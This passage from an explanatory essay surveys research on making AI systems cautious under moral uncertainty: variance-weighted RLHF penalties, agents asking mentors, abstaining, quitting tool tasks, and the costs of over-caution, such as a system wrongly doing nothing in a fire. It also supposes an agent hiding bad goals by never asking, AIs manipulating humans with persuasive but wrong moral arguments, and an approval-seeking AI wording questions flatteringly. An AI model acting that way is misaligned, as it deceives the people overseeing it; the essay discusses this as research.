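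The chief-executive AI could take "do nothing", "run the company as last year" or "do what a typical board would approve" as its reference point, and its behaviour would depend on which it used. If last year's business involved caged hens, the second would favour keeping hens in cages. Choosing the reference point is a moral decision, though it can look like a software detail.

### Building caution into training

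A chatbot doesn't usually calculate a score for each possible answer before it replies. Its caution has to come from training. Standard RLHF already penalises a model for moving away from its starting behaviour, by the same amount whether the reward is well supported or a guess. Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2025), in *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, multiply that penalty by the variance of the reward. For each answer y to a question x, training increases

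r(x, y) − σ²(x, y) ln(π(y|x) / π₀(y|x))

where r is the estimated reward, σ² its variance, and π and π₀ the probabilities that the trained model and the starting model give to the answer. With the two options above, the variances are 0.04 and 2.25, so the same shift towards an answer costs 56 times as much for the unfamiliar one.

They trained 80 models with this method and 80 without it for each combination of language model and reward. In one combination, the small model GPT-2 learned from an ensemble of ten reward models, while a larger reward model served as the true reward. The method cut the share of trained models that ended up worse than the starting model from 29% to 5%, with about the same average reward. The improvement varied a lot across other combinations. In one, the share fell from 36% to 7%, and in another, only from 48% to 41%.

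The GPT-2 result is more relevant here. In the other combinations, an AI judge imagined a diverse population rating a text's aesthetic value and gave a range, which it was told to widen where people would disagree. The range therefore measured disagreement among the imagined raters, not a lack of evidence. The noise in training also came from that range, with its midpoint as the true reward, so the system's estimate of its own uncertainty was correct by construction, which is not guaranteed for real reward models on unfamiliar cases.

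Banerjee and colleagues found that the method helped less as the uncertainty became more even across answers. That makes sense because if every answer has the same variance, the new penalty is the old one multiplied by a constant. Variance-aware training can therefore respond to a widening range only if the range is wider for the answers that are actually more uncertain.

Hahami and colleagues would instead put the caution in the reward and leave the usual penalty unchanged. For simplicity, they suggest using that penalty's existing coefficient as c, so the designer doesn't have to choose a second number, but they acknowledge that the two serve different purposes. How far a chatbot may drift from its starting style seems a poor guide to how much risk it should take in an unfamiliar moral case, such as one involving a semi-sentient bear.

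### Asking someone who knows

Rejecting an unfamiliar option and taking it are both guesses, so it is often better for the system to ask a person. It is hard to ask rarely enough that people keep answering and still ask before every choice that would lead to disaster.

*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) studies an agent that faces a long series of situations and can ask a mentor what to do in any of them. The agent's payoff in each round is its chance of avoiding catastrophe in that round, and it aims to maximise the product of these chances. Because the chances are multiplied rather than averaged, small risks add up quickly. An agent that is 99.9% safe in every round has only a 37% chance of avoiding catastrophe for a thousand rounds.

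To learn anything from the mentor, the agent must be able to apply advice about one situation to another. The paper's central assumption, called local generalization, limits how badly this can go:

|μ(x, m(x)) − μ(x, m(x′))| ≤ L‖x − x′‖

Here μ(x, a) is the chance of avoiding catastrophe after action a in situation x, m(x) is what the mentor would do in x, and L is a constant. If L is 0.1 and two situations are 0.2 apart, using the advice from one in the other lowers the chance of avoiding catastrophe by at most 0.02. At a distance of 5, the limit is 0.5, and the old advice may be close to worthless. The assumption resembles the widening rule, except that the possible damage from reusing advice grows with distance, rather than the system's uncertainty about what is right.

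Local generalization isn't enough by itself. Plaut and colleagues prove that an agent that asks its mentor for help in a shrinking share of rounds can, in the worst case, become almost certain to cause a catastrophe, even if the mentor never would. The proof divides situations into many small sections, where advice in one reveals nothing about the others. An agent that seldom asks gets no advice in most sections and has to guess there. Each guess adds little risk, but the agent makes so many that the total risk becomes large.

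The positive theorem also assumes that the mentor's policy belongs to a known class of policies simple enough for ordinary online learning. The agent follows a standard learning algorithm, which keeps the number of mistakes low. It asks the mentor whenever it hasn't seen the mentor take its intended action in a similar enough situation, which limits the harm from each mistake. As the run gets longer, the gap between the agent's and the mentor's chances of avoiding catastrophe goes to zero, and so does the share of rounds in which the agent asks. KWIK learning is stricter because it counts a single wrong prediction as failure, while this agent may make mistakes in situations similar enough to those where it has seen the mentor take the same action.

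*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim et al., 2025) extends the result to agents that must also earn a high reward in a world where some actions can't be undone. In its example, an agent faces two untried doors, one leading to permanently high reward and the other to permanently low reward. An agent that learns only by trying can do no better than guess. Under similar assumptions, an agent that can ask a mentor for help can come to perform nearly as well as the mentor while asking less and less often.

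How long this takes depends on the number n of features that describe a situation. In the first of these papers, the number of questions the system asks in T rounds grows roughly as T^((4n+1)/(4n+2)). Ignoring constants and logarithms, it would ask about 100,000 questions in a million rounds with one feature and about 720,000 with ten. Moral cases have far more than ten features that might matter. The theorem is better evidence that asking about unfamiliar cases is a sound strategy than that this version of it is practical.

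The agent also has to notice that a situation is unfamiliar. Plaut concedes that the algorithm requires perfect similarity distances, which are unrealistic. His example is a 3 mm and a 3.1 mm spot on an X-ray. If the danger of cancer jumped at exactly 3 mm, the spots would count as similar on a measure based on size, even though they were not similar for the doctor's purposes. In CoinRun, the detectors mostly missed the coin that had moved.

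Another objection is that an agent with bad goals would never ask. Plaut accepts this, and presents asking as part of training, not as a way to catch an agent that is already hiding something. If training leaves the agent unsure of its goal, it has a reason to ask, since the answer helps it pursue that goal.

### When nobody can answer

*Learning When Not to Learn* (Liaw and Plaut, 2025) removes the mentor. The agent has a policy that works well in familiar situations. In each round it can commit by following that policy or abstain and earn 0. Committing can earn at most 1 but can lose any amount. The reward for committing changes only gradually as situations become less alike, and it is positive at a central point that represents the training data. An agent that abstains doesn't find out what committing would have earned.

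The algorithm draws a boundary around the central point and divides the inside into small boxes. It always abstains outside the boundary, and inside it commits in every box until the results show that committing there is harmful. For a run of T rounds, the boundary is ln T from the central point, which is 6.9 for a thousand rounds and 13.8 for a million, because a bigger loss is tolerable over a longer run.

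The agent therefore goes ahead in a nearby box it has never tried, because a mistake there can only be moderately bad and will teach it something. It holds back in a distant box, even when it is equally uncertain about both. A single β cannot reproduce this behaviour, since it penalises uncertainty equally whether the possible loss is small or ruinous.

Liaw and Plaut prove that if the situations come independently from one fixed distribution, the average loss per round compared with the best possible choices goes to zero. They also prove that some such caution is necessary, because an agent that always commits in the first round can have an infinite expected loss if very distant situations are common enough. But no algorithm can guarantee a small average loss when runs and distances grow together. Suppose all the situations in a run of 1,000 rounds are at distance 1,000, and committing either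 earns 1 every time or loses 99 every time because the payoff falls by 0.1 per unit of distance. An agent that always abstains gives up 1,000 in the first case, but one that commits even once to find out which case it is in loses 99 in the second.

The argument depends heavily on the assumption that abstaining is always worth 0. That assumption suits an AI deciding whether to launch a product, but not one deciding whether to treat a patient.

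### Telling models that they may quit

Language-model agents can abstain by stopping a task. In *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself*, Bonagiri, Kumaraguru and colleagues (2025) tested whether agents do this sensibly when told they can. They ran 12 models on the 144 tasks of ToolEmu, a benchmark in which an agent uses simulated software tools over several steps. Another language model scored each run from 0 to 3 for safety and for helpfulness.

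Every model did the tasks with three different prompts: the normal one, the normal one with a sentence added to say it could quit, and one with detailed instructions to quit in certain cases, such as when it could not rule out negative consequences or needed more information to act safely. A researcher who knew nothing about the benchmark wrote the detailed version.

| Added to the prompt | Change in safety | Change in helpfulness |
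|---|---|---|
| Permission to quit | +0.17 | −0.01 |
| Instructions on when to quit | +0.40 | −0.03 |

A few lines of text made the models considerably safer with little loss of helpfulness. If the models had taken the instructions literally, they would have quit nearly every task, because it is hardly ever possible to rule out bad consequences completely. The small loss suggests that they read the instructions less strictly and quit mostly when there was reason to worry. Safety improved most in the Gemini, Claude and GPT models, by 0.64 on average.

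Plaut, who worked on the experiment, points out that it didn't include a prompt that asked for care without mentioning quitting, so some of the gain may come from the reminder to be safe. The tasks tested whether an agent would do damage with its tools, not whether it could recognise a strange moral question, and an agent won't quit over the bears if it sees nothing odd about them.

A model can be poorly calibrated and still stop at the right times. If its confidence is always 0.9 when it is right and 0.8 when it is wrong, those probabilities are inaccurate, but a rule to stop below 0.85 would block every wrong answer and no right ones. In another study, Plaut and two colleagues gave 15 language models multiple-choice questions from five datasets. The models trained for chat were badly calibrated, but the probability they gave their chosen answer still helped predict whether it was right,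 and it was a better predictor in more capable models. Those questions had correct answers, so the finding may not apply to dilemmas where people haven't agreed on one.

### What caution costs

Cautious systems miss good options, a problem Liampas (2023) calls "blindness to success" in *Risk-Averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design*. He compared four cautious planners in small grid worlds with unknown rewards, and subtracting the variance once from the expected reward gave the best balance. While the rewards were still uncertain, the cautious robot took very safe routes that earned much less, and under two of the harsher rules it stayed close to where it started. He adds that a large enough penalty could make a system prefer a certain harm to an uncertain benefit. With β = 3, the unfamiliar option with a mean of 2.0 scores −2.5, so a system that could not choose to do nothing would take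 a certain loss of 1 instead.

One reply is that a system which makes many choices should judge them as a set. Take 100 unfamiliar options like the one above. If their errors are independent, the total has a mean of 200 and a standard deviation of 15, so at β = 2 the set scores 170, compared with 46 for 100 familiar options. A system that rejected each unfamiliar option separately should therefore accept them all together. But if all 100 estimates depend on the same mistaken belief, the standard deviation is 150 and the set scores −100. Moral errors in AI seem more likely to be shared in this way, since a reward model that gives no weight to animal suffering will give it none in every decision and in every copy of the system.

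The better response is to reduce the uncertainty. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expected the key next step to be asking the designer follow-up questions, and Liampas built a system that does this. It collects several environments, asks the designer which of a few candidate reward functions leads to the best behaviour in each, and updates its beliefs about the true reward. When each batch of environments introduced new features, the system needed only somewhat more updates to reach the best behaviour than when all the features were present from the start. While it was still learning, its cautious planner roughly halved the variance of its rewards. In these tests, however, a program that knew the true reward answered in place of a human.

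Inaction can do harm too. If a building is on fire and the AI's only way to help is untested, the rescue scores −1.0 at β = 2, so a system that scores doing nothing at 0 wrongly does nothing. The error comes from the zero rather than from the system's caution. If people will probably die without help, so that doing nothing has a mean of −5 and a standard deviation of 1, then doing nothing scores −7 and the system attempts the rescue. Designers can fix many such cases by making the system evaluate inaction like any other option. The system should evaluate waiting for an answer the same way, because the fire keeps burning in the meantime.

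### When the people asked are out of their depth

Asking humans may not resolve a system's uncertainty as reliably as the discussion above assumes. The AI safety writer Wei Dai argued in a 2018 post, *Two Neglected Problems in Human-AI Safety*, that human values may also fail under distribution shift. A well-meaning AI could put people in situations so new that their judgments became close to random, or offer them options they could not resist. In trying to find out what people like most, it could in effect search for the cases where their judgment is worst. It might also produce wrong but very persuasive moral arguments. Dai's second problem is that other AIs might do these things on purpose.

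Random error in a person's answer makes asking less useful, but not useless. In the opening example, an exact answer about the unfamiliar plan was worth 0.12. If the person's estimate has an error with a standard deviation of 1.5, as large as the system's own uncertainty, the answer is worth only about 0.04, provided the system knows how unreliable the answer is. A system that treated the answer as exact would do worse, and one whose advisers were all charmed by the bears could do worse than if it had never asked.

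The theorems about asking do not help here, because they guarantee only that the agent will do nearly as well as its mentor. Plaut and colleagues think that high-stakes applications should have a mentor who is almost always safe, and that it may be better not to build an application that lacks one. That is reasonable for surgery, where surgeons can serve as mentors, but nobody has a record of good decisions about semi-sentient toys.

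How the question is asked also matters. Liampas notes that a person would find it very hard to judge a reward function from its weights, and suggests showing them the behaviour it leads to. When he tried getting one answer for a batch of environments instead of one for each, the system stopped converging on any reward function. For the bears, it is probably safer to ask several people separately, give them time, show them the strongest case against the plan, and ask what they would need to know before asking for a verdict. An AI that wants approval is a poor choice to write the question, because it has an incentive to find a flattering wording, just as it has an incentive to find an answer that a reward model overrates.

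### Developers' written instructions

Developers also give their models written guidance on moral questions. In the constitution it published for Claude in January 2026, Anthropic asks Claude to treat ethics with the humility suited to an open empirical question and to spread its confidence over different moral views. But Claude should keep a strong default of acting in conventional, expected ways, and should treat a conclusion that seriously conflicts with widely shared values as a sign that its reasoning has gone wrong. If it has doubts about a task, it should raise them or decline rather than take drastic steps on its own. Anthropic also tells Claude that unhelpful caution has real downsides.

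The 2025 editions of OpenAI's Model Spec rely more on keeping models within their instructions. They ask models to mention their uncertainty when it would affect what the user does, and treat a confident wrong answer as worse than no answer. Models may not take on goals of their own, such as enforcing morality. When they act as agents, they should keep side effects small and prefer steps that people can easily reverse.

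Neither document, in these versions, tells a model to grow less certain as cases move away from those humans have judged. Instead, each more or less gives the model a reference point, which is conventional conduct in one and the user's instructions in the other. This makes the settlers case easy, since no convention permits killing them. In the bears case, the AI can at least carry on with the old business and put the plan to the board, but the board would have no convention to follow either.
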